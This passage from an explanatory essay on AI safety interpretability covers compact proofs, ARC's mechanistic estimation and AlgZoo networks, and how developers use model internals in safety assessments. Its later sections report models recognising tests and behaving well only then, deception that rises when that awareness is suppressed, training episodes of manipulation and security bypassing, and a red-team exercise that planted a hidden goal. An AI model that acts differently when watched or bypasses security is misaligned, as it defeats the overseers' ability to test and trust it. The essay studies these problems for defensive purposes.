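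Such a bound supports an average-case claim without sampling error. It also supports a worst-case claim about the sequences that the proof certifies one by one, but a guarantee of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 sequences uncertified. The method is also useful for persistence claims because each strategy gives a valid bound for any weights in a network of this design. After further training, an overseer could rerun the strategy to check whether the guarantee still holds.

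### Why small errors compound

The proofs that take the least computation fail because of errors that are individually small. In these networks, the matrix that determines attention is very close to one simple pattern, which is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. That matrix is a product of smaller matrices, each also close to a simple pattern. Replacing each smaller matrix with its pattern would save a lot of computation, but it leaves a small error in each, and the proof has to bound the combined effect of those errors when the matrices are multiplied. Gross and colleagues didn't know of any structure in the errors, so they had to assume the worst combination. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the bound on accuracy trivial.

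Suppose a calculation contains 1,000 errors of size 0.01. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 10. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3. A proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless somebody can show why the errors partly cancel.

Depth makes this worse. Suppose each layer can at most double an incoming error and adds a new error of at most 0.01. After ten layers, the upper bound on the error is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10, even if the actual error never exceeds 0.05. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why a network's errors don't compound. If so, researchers could understand everything important about a large network and still be unable to prove much about it.

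### Later compact proofs

Yip and colleagues applied the method to modular addition, and Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025) applied it to other group operations. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu's team showed that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. This could help with disputes like the one over representations and cosets, since researchers can compare rival explanations by how tight a bound each one gives.

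Researchers had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to generate such a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from one set of features. The proof adds up the limits on the error layer by layer, as in the ten-layer example. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the errors were too large to give a useful bound on the whole model, but the bounds for single layers of neurons were not vacuous.

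Much of the error came from features that interact in the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, the penalised crosscoder retained 63% of the performance that its full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The failed proof was useful because it showed which part of the explanation needed work.

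### Estimates in place of proofs

An estimate doesn't have to assume the worst case. In the example with 1,000 errors, it could treat their signs as random and predict a total of about 0.3. Unlike a valid proof, however, an estimate can be wrong.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, published *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of tiny trained networks, as test cases for this approach. The centre also funded Gross and colleagues' project. In its view, an explanation of a trained network amounts to a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs, meaning a figure deduced from its weights and structure instead of from sampled runs. For a network that chooses among ten positions, "10% accurate" is a mechanistic estimate, though a very poor one. The centre uses two tests to tell good estimates from bad.

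The first test compares a mechanistic estimate with random sampling. If a network is 95.3% accurate, estimating its accuracy from N random inputs gives an average squared error of 0.953 × 0.047/N, so an estimate from 1,000 inputs is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate passes if its average squared error is no larger for the same amount of computation. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) conjectured that some mechanistic method can always pass, and called this the matching sampling principle. The method may need extra information about the network, such as a record of its training.

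The second test, surprise accounting, is stricter. A result that had a one in 2ᵏ chance of happening carries k bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row carry ten bits. A trained network's high accuracy is surprising because random weights would almost never achieve it. An explanation reduces that surprise but may depend on coincidences of its own, such as two weights being almost equal. The test adds the surprise of those coincidences to whatever surprise the explanation leaves. The centre counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into training it. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks is ten bits of selection. If an explanation of the winner depends on ten coincidences that each had a 50% chance, and no other surprise remains, the total is also ten bits and the network counts as fully understood.

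### Ten parameters

The AlgZoo networks that the centre has studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. The smallest network has two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to report the position of the smaller one.

The centre built an ideal version by hand that is always right. After the first number, its neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), the same trick as neurons P and Q in the near/far network. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0. The logits are then 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the first.

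The trained network is almost the same, but its weights are slightly off. In effect, it compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six wedges of the plane contains the point (x₀, x₁). In four of the wedges, the difference between a₀ and a₁ never changes the answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ need to be equal, and they match to about one part in 2,048.

The network therefore makes mistakes only in two thin slivers beside the line x₀ = x₁, each about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. The inputs come from a bell curve and are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the predicted error rate is (2/4,096)/2π, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

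For the second test, the centre counted 14 bits for checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 bits for checking which of a₀ and a₁ was larger in the four harmless wedges, and 22 bits for the two near-equalities, or about 40 bits in total. Training probably had to tune those near-equalities, so it plausibly involved about 40 bits of selection too. The centre is therefore fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands the network, though this comparison is a judgement because nobody measured the selection directly.

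The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. Even for a network this small, checking every region separately would be too laborious to count as an adequate explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. Their estimate roughly matched the result from sampling. They think they more or less understand the network, and they used what they learned to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

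### Recognisable parts in a network of 432 parameters

The centre's third example has 16 neurons and 432 weights, reads ten numbers, and is 95.3% accurate. Several of its neurons compute things that anyone would recognise. The table shows what four of them hold, approximately, as the network reads 3, 7 and 5:

| Number just read | Neuron 2: largest number before this one | Neuron 4: how much this one raises the maximum | Neuron 7: maximum minus this one | Neuron 6: the same, leaving out the previous number |
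|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, neuron 7 shows that the maximum is 5 + 2 = 7, while neuron 6 shows that it would be 5 + 0 = 5 if the number 7 were left out. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. Neuron 1 computes another maximum of this kind, leaving out the number two steps before the latest. The researchers extended the idea to a hand-built network with 22 neurons that computes all ten of these maxima and is 99% accurate.

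Most interpretability researchers would count this as a success, and it does establish a presence claim, but it fails both of the centre's tests. The five neurons are the easy ones, and most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to separate this way. The hand-built network shows that the method can work, but the researchers couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to it. The formulas for the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons.

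Knowing the algorithm helps surprisingly little in estimating the network's accuracy. Someone who knew only that the network "finds the second-largest number" would predict 100% accuracy, which is wrong by 4.7 percentage points. About 20 random tests would give an equally close estimate, on average. The network is 95.3% accurate, rather than 99% or 90%, because of how the approximations fail and how the other neurons respond, and the recognised parts cover neither. Checking every region is also infeasible, because each region is a combination of 160 on/off states, one for each of 16 ReLU neurons at each of ten steps.

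### Attempts since January 2026

The centre challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does. A single estimate could be right by luck, so the method has to work on average over many slightly altered copies of the network.

Several people made progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One described four neurons in terms of the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. This description fitted the neurons' activations with an R² of 0.992, though the commenter hadn't examined large parts of the network. Another found that the network reaches 100% accuracy when every input except the two largest is set to zero. That suggests its mistakes come from interference from the smaller numbers, so an account of how it handles the largest two would not explain those mistakes. The same commenter found that disabling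 almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy.

Someone replied to ask whether this account could be turned into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. The commenter offered a way to break the network's computation into linear steps, but no estimate that matched sampling. Nobody seems to have published a solution since. In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

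### Starting from random networks

The centre has therefore turned to networks with random weights, which have no learned structure. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares these networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Hilton expects the inductive step, updating the estimate as training changes the network, to be much harder.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a random network's average output without running it, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Suppose a neuron computes 3x + 4y, where x and y are independent and follow a standard bell curve. The result has a standard deviation of 5, and the average after the ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 2. Their method computes each layer's averages, variances and finer statistics from those of the previous layer. With 256 neurons per layer, its best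 versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

The most important result for safety is about rare events. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. That many sampled runs would usually have included no such event.

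Deep networks remain difficult. The centre set up a public contest on random networks, which had 32 layers in the first phase. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey by a contestant in August 2026, found that sampling-based methods led the published entries. One of the centre's own methods had a 46-fold advantage at four layers, but only a 1.3-fold advantage at 32. The highest-scoring contestants had not published their methods, so the survey can't show that no method beats sampling.

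There is also a theoretical limit on how much a mechanistic estimate can improve on sampling. The centre had conjectured that a mechanistic method can always achieve at least a logarithmic speed-up. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. This does not affect the original conjecture that some mechanistic method can always match sampling.

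### Whether safety needs so strict a standard

If nobody can fully explain a network with 432 weights, an overseer might conclude that the standard is useless for models with billions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems by the time it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. But many safety claims do not need a complete explanation. For example, there is good evidence that neurons 2 and 4 track a running maximum, even though no one can estimate their network's accuracy.

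The centre doesn't insist on full understanding either. It considers matching sampling easier and more useful than passing the surprise test. It also argues that language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely should first be able to explain the AlgZoo networks. This seems right, but it applies only to people who want a complete explanation.

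A better defence of the strict standard is that testing cannot measure some quantities that matter for safety. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a hoped-for procedure in which researchers would detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce the estimate. Recognising a few circuits would not give an overseer that probability, but this procedure could estimate it even if no sampled run had ended in catastrophe.

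For this purpose, however, an estimator would have to do better than match sampling. If a failure happens once in ten million runs, an estimator that always outputs zero has a smaller average squared error than an estimate from 1,000 random tests. It would pass the centre's first test on that quantity, but it would be useless to an overseer who needs to know whether the true figure is zero or one in ten million. The results on rare events in random networks are encouraging because they go well beyond matching sampling.

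### Guarantees that give nobody insight

A proof can be correct without helping anyone understand the network. Running the network that finds the largest number on all 16,777,216 sequences proves its exact accuracy, but a person who read the whole record would learn nothing about how it works. The penalty for proof length is meant to address this. Short proofs confirmed some facts about the networks, for example that the direct connection hardly depends on which number comes last. But Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, and they understood the mechanism before they wrote them.

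The centre goes further and gives up insight as a goal. It wants an algorithm that can produce estimates for networks of any size, and regards analysing neurons by hand as a warm-up. It says its approach is best described as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". The contest rules fit this attitude, since contestants may submit code that a language model wrote, even if they don't understand it. However, *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk on this research, suggests that the matching sampling principle could supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

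An overseer can rely on a proof without insight, because a simple program can check it. An estimate requires more trust, because researchers can compare it with sampling where failures are common but have no such check for the rarest failures. It would then be valuable to understand why the estimation method works, even if nobody understood the network.

### Choosing the quantity in advance

Both methods need someone to define the quantity of interest first. Gross and colleagues can bound anything with a formal specification, but "never undermines human control" is harder to specify than "picks the largest number". Someone must also define the inputs, because a perfect proof about the near/far network on numbers up to 100 would hold with or without T.

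Neyman and colleagues suggest building a catastrophe detector, such as a team of AI systems that investigates each output and labels it catastrophic or not, and then estimating how often it raises an alarm. This makes a vague worry measurable, but even an excellent estimate would miss any harm that the detector fails to recognise. If the detector couldn't find the sleeper agent's vulnerabilities, the correct estimate of its alarm rate on that model's code could be zero.

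The estimate also requires a mathematical description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues describe them with a bell curve, and they list real data as an open problem, since researchers have only examples of it. The problem applies to language models because nobody has a formula for what people will type.

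## What current safety assessments take from interpretability

Developers cannot wait for estimates like these, because they have to decide now whether each new model is safe to release. Their understanding of the model has to be sufficient for that decision, meaning that the facts it leaves out are very unlikely to change the decision. One good experiment might be enough to justify distrusting a test result, while letting a model run unsupervised could require far more understanding than anyone has.

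Developers publish some of their evidence in system cards, which report on a new model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's cards contain some of the clearest examples of evidence from model internals.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude models

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. The score therefore reflected this recognition, called evaluation awareness, and gave little information about how the model would behave outside tests.

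Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector, a direction in activation space that they can add or subtract to change behaviour. They derived it from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In outline, they record the activations at some layer, h₁ for a prompt that suggests a test and h₂ for a similar one that doesn't, and compute v = h₁ − h₂. In later runs, they replace each activation h at that layer with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the edit.

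Suppose the layer holds only two numbers, one for how much the text looks like a test and one for how formal it is. If the two prompts give (3, 1) and (1, 1), their difference v is (2, 0). Subtracting v from (2.5, 4) gives (0.5, 4), which leaves formality unchanged. But if the test prompt is also more formal, at (3, 2), then v is (2, 1) and the result is (0.5, 3). Any change in behaviour might then come from the lower formality.

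With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour roughly 8% of the time. The researchers were able to show that the 0% was misleading without knowing what algorithm the model used to recognise tests.

The 8% is good evidence for a presence claim, that the model had tendencies the ordinary tests no longer revealed. It is weaker evidence that the model would misbehave 8% of the time outside tests. Subtracting the vector removed only part of the model's evaluation awareness, so the true rate could be higher. The edit might also have caused some of the bad behaviour, in which case the true rate would be lower. *A Pragmatic Vision* calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Subtracting random vectors of the same length is a useful check, because a similar result would suggest that the 8% had little to do with evaluation awareness.

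Anthropic ran similar experiments on later models. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, reports only a modest effect on a range of alignment tests. The post adds that models can sometimes detect that someone has altered their activations, and nobody knows whether this affected the results.

Researchers also looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April 2026. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that they read this awareness from the model's activations, then tested whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour. Suppressing it increased deceptive behaviour more than in other recent models. If that result is right, good scores on ordinary tests are weaker evidence of safety for Mythos Preview than for its predecessors.

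### Features that flag transcripts

Anthropic also used features to search records of Mythos Preview's training. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the system card, describes an automated system that flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. The system found episodes of manipulation, bypassing security and rule-breaking. In one, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

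Finding such an episode and reading it can settle a claim that a behavior is present. The number of flags is less informative. If the cut-off is set at the top 1% of the same transcripts, a search through a million of them will flag 10,000 for each feature whether or not anything is wrong, and someone has to read them. The search also misses any episode that activates none of the chosen features, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the behavior is absent.

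In another experiment, the researchers strengthened directions associated with emotions. Strengthening positive emotions reduced deliberation and led to more destructive actions, while strengthening negative emotions had the opposite effect. Few people would have predicted this from the labels. Unlike a known algorithm, a label such as "positive emotion" has no theorems about its consequences, so researchers have to test the effect of each edit. An overseer should not assume that a claim about the effects of intervening on one such direction also holds for another with a similar name.

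None of these findings depended on matching part of the model to a known algorithm.

### A blind search for a planted problem

Developers can also test their methods on a model with a known problem. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes an exercise in which a "red team" gave a model an alignment problem by training a hidden goal into it, and several "blue teams" tried to find out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

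This is good evidence that such an audit can find a hidden objective. It is much weaker evidence that a model is safe when an audit finds nothing, partly because the blue teams knew there was something to find. An overseer also has to worry about false alarms. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden objective, and an audit detects 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 100 models, it would flag about 0.8 correctly and 9.9 wrongly, so only about 7% of the flagged models would have a hidden objective. An exercise that included some normal models would also measure the false alarm rate.

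It is also hard to say how much interpretability contributed to the success, because methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs have worked well in similar audits. In a discussion of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), one commenter suspects that these methods work partly because researchers put little effort into training the audited models to give reassuring answers. Companies train their products' answers much more heavily, so internal evidence might be more useful for auditing those products.

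### Reliable detection, or one more layer

Amodei argues for interpretability because he considers behavioural evidence weak. If the worry is that a model deceives people, its answers are poor evidence of whether it does. He wants a kind of brain scan for models that would have a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, try to correct any problems with further training, and scan it again. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, though Amodei himself bet on a sophisticated and reliable version within five to ten years.

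Researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, they had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's features.

Amodei's standard is a detection rate, which doesn't require a complete explanation. It is practical because developers can measure detection rates with planted problems. But a method that detects "most" problems supports a claim that a particular problem is absent only if someone knows how well the method detects that kind of problem.

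Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* in response to an argument that he had once accepted himself:

1. A sufficiently capable deceptive AI could imitate good behaviour perfectly.
2. Faking its internal processing would be much harder.
3. So people have to look inside a model to know whether it is deceptive.

Nanda agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws but thinks people who make this argument judge interpretability by a lower standard. Features overlap, the best tools leave errors, and researchers who find no sign of deception may simply have missed it. He suggests high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect either approach to reach that for superintelligent systems without major breakthroughs. He is less sure about what large numbers of AI researchers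 might discover.

Nanda still values interpretability because it may catch problems that other methods miss. Suppose behavioural tests and interpretability each miss 20% of deceptive models. Together they would miss only 4% if their errors were independent, but 20% if they missed the same models. Five independent checks of this quality would miss only about 0.03%. In practice, checks on the same model seldom fail independently, so an overseer should ask how accurate a new check is and how its errors differ from those of existing checks.

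The evidence so far fits Nanda's position better than Amodei's more hopeful one. The Sonnet 4.5 result came from combining a behavioural test with an internal edit, and neither alone would have revealed the problem.

One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and would not have to prove that deception is absent. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for no more than 20% to 50% of even the small parts of models that they address. At present, running only the understood part would also make a model much less capable. For example, when the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed ran on only its most important pieces, it performed only as well as it had after 8% of its training.

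### The pragmatic programme

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has built a research programme around partial understanding. Google DeepMind says researchers do not need near-complete understanding of a model to have a significant impact. The programme's researchers choose a goal for future systems, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests, and then a proxy task they can measure today, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in a current model. They try the simplest methods first.

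The team's experience with sparse autoencoders helps explain this approach. It spent much of 2024 on them and reduced their reconstruction error, but could not say what a smaller but nonzero error meant. It learned more from practical tasks. For instance, it had expected probes built on autoencoder features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were better at finding things that nobody had thought to look for. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, they did not outperform a steering vector made from two prompts.

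On this view, an explanation is good enough if it leads to success on the right task. *Balancing rigor and utility* (2026) broadly supports the programme but objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking the real goal. *A Pragmatic Vision* does advise researchers to keep looking for such failures. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but fail on strategic deception.

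Sonnet 4.5 shows why the objection is serious. Anthropic's alignment tests were themselves a proxy, and a score of exactly 0% made their failure easy to notice. A drop from 8% to 5% might have looked like ordinary progress. An explanation of how the model recognises tests would have helped, because Anthropic could have used it to predict which tests would stop working.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that work on improving scores will crowd out work on understanding. Nanda has moved in the other direction. According to MATS's profile *Neel Nanda*, he grew more pessimistic about complete explanations in mid-2024, and in September 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

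### The ambitious programme and its critics

In *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends trying to understand networks fully. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives small and sometimes misleading clues. Examining the mechanism is more like using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

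Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become much smaller. The GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* use about half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers trained these models from scratch to be easy to interpret. The models were trained on Python code, and each task was a choice between two completions.

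Gao would judge an explanation by whether it can replace part of the model. Researchers would replace a feature's real activations with the ones its description predicts, or scrub everything a proposed circuit treats as irrelevant, then check that the model performs as well as before. He accepts that the strongest tests of this kind currently give every method a score of "precisely zero". No model could be released today under that standard, so it is useful as a research target but not as a rule for overseers. AlgZoo includes a network of only 432 parameters that remains unexplained, which suggests the target is far off.

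A commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone could reach it, because no one can keep every detail of a large model in mind. Even answering one question perfectly, the commenter adds, would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. This doubt has held for language models so far, but Alex's guarantee about the MD5 network shows that it doesn't hold for every network.

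Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the ambitious goal in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone can compress its behaviour into a paragraph. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

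Some interpretability findings have held up poorly when researchers changed the dataset or the format of the task. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different dataset. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

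Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to measure or change properties such as honesty. They think it would be enough to set a safety objective and check directly whether the model's representations meet it.

Their point about unusual cases is strong, but it also applies to their own proposal. A direction that tracks honesty on most prompts is also a compressed description, and it could fail on the same rare prompts. They wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". The Sonnet 4.5 result, later that year, is a clear practical return, but it came from a steering vector, the kind of tool they recommend. So it supports looking inside models more than it supports explaining them mechanism by mechanism.

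### Five ways to judge an interpretability claim

In 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed judging interpretability methods on five dimensions. Applied to the Sonnet 4.5 result, they suggest questions that an overseer could put to a developer:

| Dimension | What it measures | Question about the 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether estimates of a component's importance match the effects of intervening on it | Does the vector change behaviour as much as the researchers predicted? |
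| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified components account for | How much evaluation awareness was left? |
| Stability | Whether a finding survives changes that should not matter | Would a different pair of prompts also give about 8%? |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | Did the edit affect anything besides evaluation awareness? |
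| Human interpretability | Whether people can use the explanation | Does it help people predict which tests the model will fail? |

Each dimension has proposed measures. To measure stability, for example, researchers can reword a prompt, calculate an edit's effect on each version, divide the variance of the effects by their mean square, and subtract the result from 1. If the effect is 2 for one wording and 0 for another, the variance is 1 and the mean square is 2, so the score is 0.5. Equal effects would score 1. To measure human interpretability, researchers can compare how well people predict a model's behaviour with and without the explanation. If people get 70% of predictions right without it and 85% with it, the explanation's utility is 15 percentage points. This is probably the most useful figure for an overseer, but studies with human participants are expensive.

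Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary. A bigger problem for safety is that most of these measures average over chosen inputs, which can hide a mechanism that is rarely active.

They give a hypothetical example of the false confidence this can create. A team reports that it "found no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computations, but the circuit is in the other 70%. In another example, a team checks the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and misses one with a harmless-looking description. They recommend stating exactly what the search covered, for instance by reporting that it found no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. An overseer can easily see from this wording that the claim is much weaker.

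They think developers should generally be able to release AI services that meet well-defined practical thresholds, even without a complete explanation, with exceptions for high-stakes uses.

### Explanations written by AI systems

Nobody can describe millions of features by hand, so researchers increasingly use AI systems to do it. In a standard method, one model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes a description, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". A second model uses the description to predict the feature's activations on new texts, and researchers compare these predictions with the real activations.

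This makes each description testable, but a model that misdescribes one kind of feature may repeat the mistake thousands of times. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of the explanations, perhaps 5%. If 20 out of 1,000 explanations are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one. If only one is wrong, the chance is 5%. Random review can therefore help estimate the overall error rate, but it is likely to miss a rare, important mistake. Barez and colleagues also recommend testing the system on features people already understand, and they want regulators to treat unchecked explanations only as hypotheses.

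Some newer tools describe individual activations in words. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use one model to write the description and another to reconstruct the activation from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the description is true. Barez and colleagues warn that tools of this general kind can infer the prompt and guess an explanation from it. For example, if a model is processing a suspicious invoice, such a tool might mention fraud because the invoice looks fraudulent, whether or not the model represents fraud.

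According to *White-Box Interpretability*, the assessment of Mythos Preview treated consistent mentions of a concept across several positions in a text as solid evidence. That would help filter out random errors, but not guesses based on the prompt, which could be the same at every position. A better test would be to remove the supposed concept from the activations and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

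Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the system card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions, and the model called the draft a fair summary. This check could catch omissions in the draft, but it adds little evidence about the model itself. Barez and colleagues think models' reports about themselves are useful for generating hypotheses but cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective.

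Even a correct explanation might be too long for anyone to follow. In the discussion of *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, one participant argues that the main obstacle is people's limited ability to comprehend a full explanation, and that this would remain even if engineers had designed the whole system. An overseer doesn't need a full explanation, but should at least know what the explanation predicts, what result would refute it, and how often the same method fails on cases with known answers.

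The evidence also has to persuade people who did not collect it. A commenter on Nanda's post doubts that internal evidence alone could convince others that a model is deceptive. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment largely avoided this problem because its result was the model's behaviour after the edit, which people could read without having to understand its activations.
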